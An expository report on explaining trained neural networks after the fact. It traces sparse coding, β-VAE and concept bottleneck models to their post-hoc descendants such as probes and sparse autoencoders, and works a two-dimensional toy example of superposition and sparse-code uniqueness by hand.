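# Sparse coding, β-VAE and concept bottleneck models as after-the-fact explanations of neural networks

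## What it means to explain a network after it has been trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on examples. A trained network can grade x-rays or continue a text well without anyone knowing how, because the weights aren't labeled with what they do. Interpretability researchers try to describe what happens inside such networks in terms that people can read and check.

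Three older methods come up often in that research. In sparse coding, Olshausen and Field (1996, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*) described small pieces of photographs as sums of a few elementary patterns. The β-VAE of Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017, *β-VAE*) is a network that learns to generate images from a short list of numbers, ideally one for each property of the scene. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020, *Concept Bottleneck Models*) built classifiers that first predict concepts, meaning properties that people can name and label, such as "bone spur", and then compute their answer from those predictions alone. None of these three papers explained a network that had already been trained, although papers on interpretability often cite them as ways of doing so, and later methods derived from each one do.

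### Layers, activations and directions

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear step (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a particular input is its activation, written h. Activations in real networks are long, holding 512 and 1,024 numbers in the two small language models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

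An activation of two numbers is a point in a plane, and one of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Most methods in this report rest on the hypothesis that each concept has its own direction in that space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. This need not be true of a nonlinear network. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested it in *From superposition to sparse codes* by giving an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. Adding the first two activations gave a vector close to the third, and photographs of a dog and a cat gave the same result. Over ten further examples, the match beat a baseline in the activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88), so the additivity comes from the network and not from the pictures. Ten examples are a small sample,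 and pictures of two objects are probably an easy case for addition.

A small made-up layer will serve as the running example. Its activations have only two numbers, and it carries three concepts along these unit vectors:

- striped: (1, 0)
- red: (−0.5, 0.866)
- round: (−0.5, −0.866)

Each concept is either on or off, and the activation is the sum of the vectors that are on.

| Concepts on | Activation h |
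|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) |
| striped | (1, 0) |
| red | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| round | (−0.5, −0.866) |
| striped and red | (0.5, 0.866) |
| striped and round | (0.5, −0.866) |
| red and round | (−1, 0) |
| all three | (0, 0) |

The layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. As a result, an input that is only red has a component of −0.5 along the striped direction, even though it is not striped. The table also shows that "all three" and "none" give the same activation.

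The triangular arrangement comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on synthetic inputs to see when superposition appears. With five input properties and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important properties when all five were always present. When each property was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. For three properties of equal importance and equal rarity, the best arrangement in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle, as here. Rare properties can share dimensions because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this geometry carries over to full-sized networks.

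### Probes and autoencoders

The simplest way to read an activation h is with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to detect a concept from h. It computes a score w·h + b, where w is a direction and b a constant, and classifies the concept as present if the score is positive. In the running example, a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −0.25 classifies "striped" correctly in seven of the eight rows. It fails when all three concepts are on, because that row has the same h as the row with no concepts on, so no classifier that uses only h could distinguish them.

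Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they take measurements at many places without influencing the network. When they probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the class of the image, the error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block of layers. But they also found that the probes' error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across the layers of a small digit classifier with random weights, before any training. A probe can therefore succeed on a layer that has learned nothing. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, note that probes in general show that information is decodable, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, a researcher has to set a concept to a chosen value inside the network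 and observe the output.

Unlike probes, autoencoders do not need labelled examples. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which turns a vector into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt vector. An autoencoder free to copy its input would learn nothing of interest, so its designers restrict the code, for instance by making it short or by penalising non-zero entries.

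The second restriction gives the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds another network's activations from a sparse code, meaning a code whose entries are mostly zero. Its decoder holds a set of directions called the dictionary. Each direction is called an atom, and each entry of the code, together with its atom, is called a feature. An ideal SAE for the running example would have three atoms, equal to the three concept vectors, and would turn the activation (0.5, 0.866) into the code (1, 1, 0). This dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms (three) than the space has dimensions (two). The SAE has its own weights, which must be trained, but the network under study doesn't change.

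### Post-hoc and built-in methods

Researchers apply post-hoc methods, such as probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), after a network has been trained, and leave its weights unchanged. Built-in methods, such as the concept bottleneck in its original form, shape the network's representation while it is still learning.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, draw the same distinction between methods but use a different test. They call a method intrinsic, or built-in, if its readable parts are on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. The two tests usually agree, but they give different results when someone freezes a trained image network, places a layer of concepts on top of it and trains a new final classifier on those concepts. This method counts as post-hoc here because the old weights have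 not changed, but it is intrinsic under the paper's test because every prediction of the new system runs through the concepts. Such a method most directly explains the new system, and separate evidence is needed to show how far the explanation also holds for the original network.

The argument for building readability into a network is that post-hoc tools only approximate it. An SAE reconstructs an activation with some error, and Gao and colleagues point out that the explanation omits whatever is in that error. Madsen and colleagues weakened the usual objection that readable models perform worse. They trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, from the start with a concept layer just before its output and a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The concept layer takes up 4 percent of the parameters. The model's average benchmark score came within about 10 percent of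 that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

None of this helps someone examine a network that somebody else has already trained. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) criticises concept bottlenecks because they require retraining and cannot analyse existing models. Post-hoc methods remain necessary as long as most networks in use lack readable parts.

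### Sparse, disentangled and named

Descriptions of a good code tend not to distinguish three properties, although a code can have any one of them without the other two. A code is sparse if few of its entries are active for any one input. It is disentangled if each entry changes with only one generative factor, which is a property that varies in the process producing the data. It is named if someone has matched its entries to human labels.

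A code can be sparse without having entries we can name. For example, we could add up a photograph's pixel values, divide by 1,000, and use the remainder to choose which one of a code's 1,000 entries to switch on. This code is extremely sparse because each photograph activates only one entry, but we can't name the entries because they don't correspond to any property of the scene.

A code can be disentangled without being sparse or having named coordinates. Suppose a program draws discs that vary in horizontal position and size, and a network trained without labels encodes each drawing as two numbers, one for position and one for size. Moving the disc changes only the position number, so the code is disentangled. It is not sparse, because both numbers are nonzero for nearly every drawing. The coordinates also have no descriptive names until someone varies each one and looks at the result.

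Suppose we train one probe for "beard" and another for "necktie" on photographs of celebrities. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) describe how the probes can learn similar directions because beards and neckties often occur together in pictures of men. Adding the necktie direction to an activation may then add facial hair as well. The scores have clear names, but each one responds to the other's concept, and both are nonzero for almost every photograph.

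Research on real models confirms the gap between the first property and the third. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the features of SAEs fitted to models that process both images and text. Most features scored low on interpretability, usefulness for steering the model's output, or both, and concepts that users wanted were often absent from the dictionary. The gap remains even when a method starts from named concepts. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, compared concept bottleneck models with several kinds of sparsity penalty on datasets where the true concepts are known. Models with comparable accuracy behaved very differently, and some had achieved their accuracy by departing from what the concept labels mean.

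### Identifiable descriptions

A description is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from the order and scale of its parts. If two researchers fit the same kind of code to the same activations and get different directions that reconstruct the activations equally well, neither has much reason to claim they have found the parts the network uses.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, wrote this down for finished networks. Let z be the list of true generative factors behind an input, and suppose that the activation is h = Dz for some invertible matrix D, so that the factors are present but mixed. A discovery method returns a matrix M whose rows are its proposed directions. The method identifies the factors if it guarantees

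Mh = PSz for every z,

where P only reorders the entries and S only multiplies each entry by a nonzero constant. Take two factors with the values 2 and 5. A method that always swaps them, doubles one and flips the sign of the other would return (10, −2), which is acceptable. A method that returns their sum and difference, (7, −3), fails. It has lost no information, but each of its coordinates still mixes both factors.

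Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved in *Complete or Sparse* that if a classifier reaches the lowest possible loss and its layer has enough dimensions, the part of the activation that the classifier uses is a linear mixture of the generative factors. Recovering the individual factors from this mixture requires further assumptions. It is enough, for example, that at most k factors are active at once and that any 2k of the factors' directions are linearly independent.

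The running example shows how the second assumption helps. Any two of its three directions are linearly independent, so if at most one concept is ever on (k = 1), the sparsest code is always the right one. If two concepts can be on, the same guarantee would require any four directions to be linearly independent, but a plane has at most two independent directions. For example, the activation (0.5, 0.866) is both striped plus red and round with a weight of −1. The second description is wrong, but a method that looks only for the sparsest code picks it because it uses one atom instead of two. Forbidding negative weights fixes this case, but not the input with all three concepts on, whose sparsest code is empty.

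For a real network, nobody has the list z of true factors to compare against, so Klindt and colleagues instead measure how readable the recovered features are. Such measures are useful, but a readable feature can still be a mixture of the true factors, and people may have no word for some of those factors.

### What the three original papers did

Even Leemann and colleagues, who are careful about definitions, list Koh and colleagues' work among methods that explain a trained model post-hoc. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) groups probes, SAEs and concept bottlenecks as maps from a network's internal representation to concepts. This describes the algebra fairly, but it leaves out when the map was created and whether the network had to adapt to it.

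Olshausen and Field asked why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular places and angles. They had no network to explain, and instead cut 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest and learned 192 patterns from which to rebuild the patches. Higgins and colleagues trained their models from scratch on unlabelled pictures of faces and chairs, and the pressure towards disentangled coordinates acted throughout training.

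Koh and colleagues trained concept bottleneck models on triples of an input, its concept labels and the answer, and presented this approach as an alternative to post-hoc analysis. They used 36,369 knee x-rays with 10 clinical concepts and 11,788 photographs of birds with 112 attributes. Linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier got 9.3 percent of the concept labels wrong, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 percent for the bottleneck models, which also did better on the x-rays. The ordinary networks therefore did not represent these concepts in a form that a linear probe could read as accurately. The paper also mentions the β-VAE as one of the models designed to learn more interpretable representations, which might make post-hoc analysis work better.

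| Original method | What its authors fitted it to | Labels it needed | Descendant for a finished network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (Olshausen and Field) | Patches of photographs | None | Sparse autoencoders on activations (Cunningham and colleagues) |
| β-VAE (Higgins and colleagues) | Whole images, with a new generative model | None for training; some can help in choosing β | Disentangling of concept directions (Erogullari and colleagues) |
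| Concept bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | Images, with a classifier trained for the purpose | Concepts and answers | Post-hoc concept bottlenecks |

The resemblance is closest in the first row. Cunningham and colleagues treat the search for directions in a language model as the same mathematical problem that Olshausen and Field studied, with activations in place of image patches. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features.

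The two methods in the second row share only their aim. Erogullari and colleagues learn concept directions in a trained network from labelled examples and penalise overlap between them, whereas the β-VAE is trained from scratch, without labels for its factors.

*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes post-hoc concept bottlenecks as projecting the activations of an existing network onto a set of concept vectors. Some recent versions also use sparse coding. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) starts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and fits a sparse autoencoder to the output of its image encoder. A second model then proposes a name for each feature based on the images that activate it most strongly. Koh and colleagues instead started with named concepts and trained the network to predict them.

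## Sparse coding: describing data with few active elements

Olshausen and Field built their 1996 model on a conjecture about photographs: any one image needs only a few descriptors out of a large set. The model writes a patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns, which they call basis functions:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y), φᵢ is the i-th basis function and aᵢ is its coefficient. The basis functions are the atoms of a dictionary, and all patches share them. Each patch has its own coefficients, which make up its code.

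Many dictionaries can rebuild the same patches. To choose among them, Olshausen and Field minimise the cost

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels. It is the squared reconstruction error. The other term is a sparseness penalty, a charge on every active coefficient. The constant λ sets the price of activity relative to error, and σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for the function S and got similar results with each. All three charge less for one large coefficient than for two moderate ones with the same sum of squares. With log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, for example, the code (1, 0) costs 0.69 and the code (0.71, 0.71) costs 0.81.

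### Two alternating steps

Training alternates between the coefficients and the basis functions. In the coefficient step, the basis functions stay fixed and the coefficients settle for one image at a time, according to

rate of change of aᵢ = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ).

The number bᵢ measures how well basis function i matches the image. Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between functions i and j, so the middle term subtracts whatever the active functions already account for. The last term pulls the coefficient towards zero. The coefficients stop changing when the three terms cancel.

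In the dictionary step, each basis function changes by

Δφᵢ = η ⟨aᵢ (I − Î)⟩,

where Î is the rebuilt image, η is a small step size and the brackets denote an average over many images. Each function therefore shifts towards whatever the reconstruction missed in the images where that function was active. Repeating the two steps leads to basis functions whose weaker coefficients can shrink to zero with little damage to the reconstruction.

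The procedure also has to control the length of the basis functions. Doubling every function and halving every coefficient leaves the rebuilt image unchanged but lowers the penalty, so without a constraint the functions would keep growing. Olshausen and Field adjusted the lengths during training so that every coefficient had the same variance.

### The penalty as a prior

Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, showed that the cost also has a statistical meaning. Suppose that nature produces an image by drawing each coefficient independently from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and occasional large values, adding up the basis functions, and then adding Gaussian noise with variance σ_N². The probability of the image given the coefficients, and the prior probability of the coefficients, are then

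P(I | a, φ) ∝ exp(−|I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ|² / 2σ_N²) and P(a) ∝ Πᵢ exp(−β S(aᵢ)).

Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives E divided by 2σ_N², plus a constant, with λ = 2σ_N²β. Minimising E over the coefficients therefore finds the most probable code for the image. With β = 1, the penalty log(1 + a²) corresponds to a Cauchy prior, proportional to 1/(1 + a²).

The prior is a product over i, so it treats the coefficients as independent. The penalty for one coefficient is the same whether or not any other is active, which is correct only if the causes of the image occur independently. Olshausen gave natural images as an example of data that may have no linear code with independent coefficients, and suggested a prior that includes dependencies between coefficients.

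Finding the most likely dictionary requires summing the probability of an image over all the codes that could have produced it. This sum is intractable, so the 1996 algorithm uses only the best code, which is a reasonable approximation when the noise is low. The sum becomes easy when there is no noise and as many linearly independent basis functions as input dimensions, because only one code then fits each image. In this case the problem is the same as independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into statistically independent sources.

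### What the algorithm learned

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images whose components they knew. They made one set from individual pixels that switched on independently, another from gratings (wave patterns that fill the image), and a third from overlapping Gabor functions (short, localised stripes). Starting from random basis functions, the algorithm recovered the components of all three sets. These are the paper's only direct tests of recovery, since nobody knows the true components of a photograph, or whether it has any.

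In the main experiment they trained 192 basis functions on patches of photographs, which they filtered first because squared error otherwise gives too much weight to coarse variations in brightness. They updated the functions once every 100 patches, and the functions were stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

Most of the learned functions were small oriented stripes, at various positions, angles and scales. They resembled the patterns of light that drive simple cells in the visual cortex, known as the cells' receptive fields. On average, the functions were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for the cells, and responded to a frequency band of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for the cells.

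| Coefficients of natural patches | Random basis functions | Learned basis functions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 4.6 bits | 4.0 bits |
| Kurtosis | 7.0 | 20 |

Kurtosis is high when most values are close to zero and a few are large. Entropy measures how spread out the values are. The separate entropies of the coefficients add up to more than their joint entropy unless the coefficients are independent, so lowering the separate entropies while preserving the image makes the coefficients less dependent on each other. The learned code's squared error was 10 percent of the variance of the images. Both columns of the table use the same penalty setting, so the penalty alone accounts for some of the sparseness and learning accounts for the rest.

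The experiment is good evidence that sparseness and faithful reconstruction are enough to produce such receptive fields. It is weaker evidence that the cortex works this way, because other algorithms based on similar principles might produce the same patterns, as Olshausen and Field acknowledged. Their model also did not explain some properties of simple cells, such as sensitivity to the direction of motion.

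They contrasted their result with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Applied to 8-by-8 patches, PCA gave 64 patterns that were not localised, most of which looked nothing like known receptive fields. It gave almost the same patterns for artificial images that matched natural images in strength at each spatial frequency but had random alignment between frequencies. PCA therefore can't detect edges, which depend on that alignment.

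The running example shows the same weakness in two dimensions. If inputs that are only striped, only red and only round are equally common, their activations have the same variance in every direction, so PCA cannot single out one pair of perpendicular axes. Even if the variances differed, it could return only two directions, not three.

### More basis functions than dimensions

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studied dictionaries with more basis functions than the input has effective dimensions. Effective dimensions are the independent ways the input can vary. An image patch can have fewer of these than it has pixels, for example after filtering removes fine detail.

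In the overcomplete case the basis functions are not linearly independent, so infinitely many codes rebuild any input. The penalty selects a code that uses only the functions needed for that input. As a result, the code is not a linear function of the input. With exactly as many independent functions as dimensions, the coefficients that rebuild the sum of two inputs are the sum of the coefficients for each. This may not hold for an overcomplete dictionary, because a function useful for one input can become unnecessary once the other is added. Olshausen and Field proposed this nonlinearity as an explanation for weak nonlinearities that physiologists had measured in simple cells.

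An overcomplete basis can also better approximate the probability distribution underlying the data, according to Lewicki and Sejnowski in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*.

### A decomposition by hand

The atoms of the running example are striped (1, 0), red (−0.5, 0.866) and round (−0.5, −0.866). They sum to zero, so adding the same number t to all three coefficients does not change the rebuilt activation. The codes that exactly rebuild the activation (0.5, 0.866) therefore form a line, (1 + t, 1 + t, t). The table gives four points on this line and uses the sum of absolute values as the penalty.

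| t | Code (striped, red, round) | Active atoms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| −2/3 | (0.33, 0.33, −0.67) | 3 | 1.33 |
| −1 | (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 |

The correct code, striped plus red, has twice the penalty of minus round. If coefficients cannot be negative, it has the lowest penalty, because t cannot fall below zero. The code in the third row minimises the sum of squares instead. This spreads the activity over all three atoms, so squared size is a poor sparseness penalty.

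The coefficient step from the 1996 algorithm corrects for overlap between the atoms that make up an activation. The direct matches of the three atoms with (0.5, 0.866) are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and every pair of atoms overlaps by −0.5. The match for striped is only 0.5 because red partly cancels it. When red has the coefficient 1, the overlap term adds the missing 0.5, and the coefficient for striped can settle at 1. A linear probe along the striped direction outputs 0.5 because it cannot correct for red.

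These costs assume perfect reconstruction. Minimizing the full cost E allows some error in exchange for a smaller penalty. With λ = 0.2 and non-negative coefficients, the best code is (0.8, 0.8, 0), with a total cost of 0.36 (0.04 for the error and 0.32 for the penalty). The right concepts are active in this code, but their strength is understated by a fifth. With negative coefficients allowed, the best code is (0, 0, −0.9), with a total cost of 0.19.

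With all three concepts on, the correct code (1, 1, 1) costs 3, while the empty code rebuilds the same activation at no cost.

### Four premises

Sparse coding assumes that data arise as a sum of atoms. This assumption fails in photographs where one object hides another, because the front object's brightness values replace those of the object behind it instead of adding to them. It would also fail in the running example if the layer replaced negative numbers with zero. An input that is only round would give (0, 0), the same as an empty input. Striped alone would give (1, 0) and red alone (0, 0.866), but the two together would still give (0.5, 0.866) instead of the sum, (1, 0.866). A later section explains why, when factors are mixed nonlinearly, their independence is not enough in general to recover them.

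The mixing in the worked example is perfectly linear. Both failures occur because the example breaks a different premise, that few causes are active at once. Two active concepts are already too many to guarantee the right code when coefficients can be negative, and when three are active, the activation contains no trace of them.

The prior also assumes that causes occur independently. If striped and red each appear in 10 percent of inputs, independence implies that both appear together in 1 percent. But if all striped things are red, both appear together in 10 percent. A dictionary with the atoms red, round and (0.5, 0.866) can then reconstruct every input, and it lowers the penalty for describing a striped red thing from 2 to 1. The third atom stands for "striped and red", and no atom stands for "striped" alone. Concept hierarchies always create such dependence, since every dog, for example,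 is an animal. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that existing sparse autoencoders fail to capture hierarchical concepts faithfully.

The striped red inputs also break the fourth premise, that the data are numerous and varied enough. Every striped input is red, so nothing in the data separates the two features. If a few striped inputs were not red, the features would still not be independent, but those few inputs would reveal the striped direction.

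### When the code is unique

For a known dictionary, the exact condition depends on a number called the spark. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the atoms. Its spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. The running example has spark 3, because any two atoms are independent and all three sum to zero. PlanetMath's *uniqueness of a sparse solution* gives the theorem, due to Donoho and Elad: every activation has at most one code with k or fewer active atoms if and only if

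k < spark(D)/2.

This is the same as the earlier requirement that any 2k directions be linearly independent. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) proves that the code is unique by comparing two codes that rebuild the same vector. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of atoms that sums to zero. If each code has at most k active atoms, this combination has at most 2k, which is fewer than the spark. So few atoms can sum to zero only if all their coefficients are zero, so the two codes must be equal.

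*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) also proves the converse. If 2k or fewer atoms can cancel, splitting them between the two sides of the equation, with at most k on each side, gives two different codes for the same vector. This caused the problem in the running example, where striped + red + round = 0 becomes striped + red = −round.

The condition is much less restrictive in higher dimensions. Bruckstein and colleagues note that a dictionary with independent Gaussian random entries in n dimensions has spark n + 1 with probability 1. With such a dictionary, a code for an activation of 512 numbers is unique if it has at most 256 active atoms.

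Unfortunately, computing the spark of a particular dictionary requires a search through combinations of atoms. An easier quantity to compute is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute overlap between any two atoms of unit length. It gives a cautious guarantee: a code is the sparsest possible if its number of active atoms is below

½(1 + 1/μ).

In the running example μ = 0.5, so the guarantee covers one active atom, the same as the spark condition. In larger dictionaries, the guarantee covers far fewer active atoms than the spark condition does. For 2,048 atoms in 512 dimensions, μ cannot be less than about 0.038, so the guarantee covers at most 13 active atoms. Klindt and colleagues use a less restrictive result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Recovery is possible with high probability if the number of dimensions exceeds a constant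 times k log(m/k), where m is the number of atoms. For 2,048 atoms and 50 active ones, k log(m/k) is about 186.

Even a unique sparsest code may be hard to find. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But Bruckstein and colleagues prove that, under the coherence condition, two practical methods find the sparsest code exactly. One picks the exact reconstruction with the smallest sum of absolute coefficient values, weighted by atom length. The other repeatedly adds the atom that most reduces the remaining error and refits the coefficients.

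Requiring non-negative coefficients can give a stronger kind of uniqueness. In *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique*, Elad, Zibulevsky and Bruckstein (2008) show that a sufficiently sparse non-negative code is the only non-negative code if some direction has a positive overlap with every atom. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) shows that such a direction is also necessary. The running example has none, because its atoms sum to zero and so their overlaps with any direction also sum to zero. This is why the non-negative codes (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 0) rebuild the same activation. Choosing the non-negative code with the smallest coefficients still gives the right answer in seven of the eight rows of the original table, failing only in the row with three concepts on.

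### When the dictionary is unique

Interpretability researchers don't know the dictionary in advance, so they have to learn it together with the codes. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that many pairs of dictionaries and codes can produce the same reconstruction, especially in the overcomplete case.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions that rule this out. Suppose the true dictionary has spark greater than 2k, every true code has at most k active atoms, and the data include enough examples of every combination of k atoms. Then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs all the data with at most k active atoms per example matches the true one, except for the order and scale of its atoms. The theorem does not require the causes to be independent.

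The simplest case is k = 1, where the running example needs just three activations: one striped, one red and one round. Any rival dictionary must express each activation as a multiple of a single atom. No two activations are parallel, so each needs a different atom. The rival dictionary's three atoms must therefore point along the three concept directions or directly opposite to them.

For larger k, Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random examples of each combination are enough. Because the number of combinations grows quickly with k, 192 atoms, as in the 1996 experiment, would require 55,008 examples for k = 2, about 4.6 million for k = 3 and about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ for k = 10. The 400,000 presentations in that experiment would reach this number only up to k = 2. However, far fewer may be enough, and Hillar and Sommer cite computer experiments that succeeded with less data.

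Later results relax the conditions. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that some or all atoms can be recovered from noisy data even if the dictionary fails the spark condition, its assumed size is too large, or only a polynomial number of combinations appear. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) shows that a learning criterion can have a local optimum near the true dictionary even with more active atoms than the spark condition allows, so an algorithm that starts close enough could find that optimum. For dictionaries that are not overcomplete, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) proves that the dictionary is unique for noiseless data if there are enough data points and they are well spread over the subspaces spanned by all but one of the atoms.

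Uniqueness theorems describe the best solution but do not guarantee that training will find it. The dictionary learning objective is not convex, so training can stop at a dictionary that is only locally optimal. Hillar and Sommer leave open the question of when training is certain to converge.

Hillar and Sommer also describe a case where a correct dictionary is hard to recognise. Researchers compressed 16-by-16 image patches to half their dimensions with a random matrix and applied sparse coding to the result. The learned atoms looked like noise, but the familiar oriented stripes reappeared when the researchers correlated each coefficient with the original patches. The codes were right, and the atoms looked random only because they were in the compressed space. Hillar and Sommer conclude that visible structure in the atoms should not be the only test of whether sparse coding has worked.

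## Sparse codes of a trained network's activations

Researchers use sparse coding as a post-hoc method by applying it to activations instead of image patches. They run a trained network on a large collection of inputs, record one layer's activation h for each input, and learn a dictionary from these vectors. Olshausen and Field's alternating procedure could learn the dictionary, but it solves a separate optimisation problem for every vector, which takes a lot of computation now that researchers often train on 500 million activations or more.

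### From a search to an encoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with an encoder that computes the code in one pass:

a = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Da + d

The columns of D are the atoms, a is the code and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. W holds the encoder's weights, b and d are constant vectors, and the function σ sets most entries of the code to zero. In the basic version, training adjusts W, D, b and d together to minimise the average of

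|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ.

This is the cost E of sparse coding, with the sum of the coefficients as the penalty. The penalty needs no absolute values because σ makes every coefficient non-negative. Training could again lower the penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients, without making the code sparser. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues hold the atoms at unit length, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom.

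*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the encoder as a form of amortised inference, because it is trained once and then reused for every later input. The encoder returns a code immediately, but that code is less precise than one found by search.

SAEs differ mainly in σ. In the table, u is a feature's score, meaning its entry in Wh + b.

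| Variant | Coefficient of the feature | What controls sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | u if u is positive, otherwise 0 | The penalty λ Σᵢ aᵢ (an L1 penalty) |
| Top-K | u if u is positive and among the k largest scores, otherwise 0 | The number k |
| JumpReLU | u if u exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, otherwise 0 | The thresholds and a penalty on the number of active features |

The L1 penalty makes active coefficients too small, as in the earlier code (0.8, 0.8, 0) for striped plus red. Top-K and JumpReLU limit how many features are active without penalizing the size of their coefficients. BatchTopK, a common variant of Top-K, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others.

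Suppose the rows of W are the three concept vectors of the running example, and b and d are zero. The activation (0.5, 0.866), which represents striped and red, gets the scores 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A ReLU encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), and so does Top-K with k = 2. The right features are active, but at half strength, so the rebuilt activation is half as long as the original.

### What the method assumes about the network

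Using the equation ĥ = Da + d means assuming that each concept lies along a direction and that the contributions of the concepts present add up. *From Flat to Hierarchical* states the full hypothesis behind SAEs as three conditions: the dictionary has many more atoms than the space has dimensions, any two atoms overlap by at most a small amount ε, and only a small fraction of the atoms are active for any input.

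These conditions are compatible in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of directions that can overlap by less than a fixed ε grows exponentially with the dimension. A plane has room for only a few such directions. The concepts in the running example overlap by 0.5, so they interfere much more than the hypothesis allows.

The encoder computes each feature from a single linear score, and every other active concept adds its overlap to that score. If many concepts are active, even small overlaps can add up to a false reading. The L1 penalty also keeps sparse coding's assumption that causes are independent, but real concepts often occur together.

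### The first results on language models

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether SAE features of small language models were interpretable. They had GPT-4 describe each feature from text on which it was active, then scored the description by how well it predicted the feature's activity on other text. On average, SAE features scored higher than directions from PCA or independent component analysis, random directions, and individual coordinates of the activation. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. Many features were also hard to describe. The first five in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

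Templeton and colleagues then trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images of it, although the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text.

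Larger dictionaries were less efficient. Over ten million tokens, 2 percent of features stayed inactive in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. Going from 4 to 34 million features therefore increased the number of active features only from about 2.7 million to 11.7 million.

These experiments showed that the method finds readable features in a large commercial model, but not that those features are the parts the model computes with. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no rigorous way to test this.

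### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and compared each pair's directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

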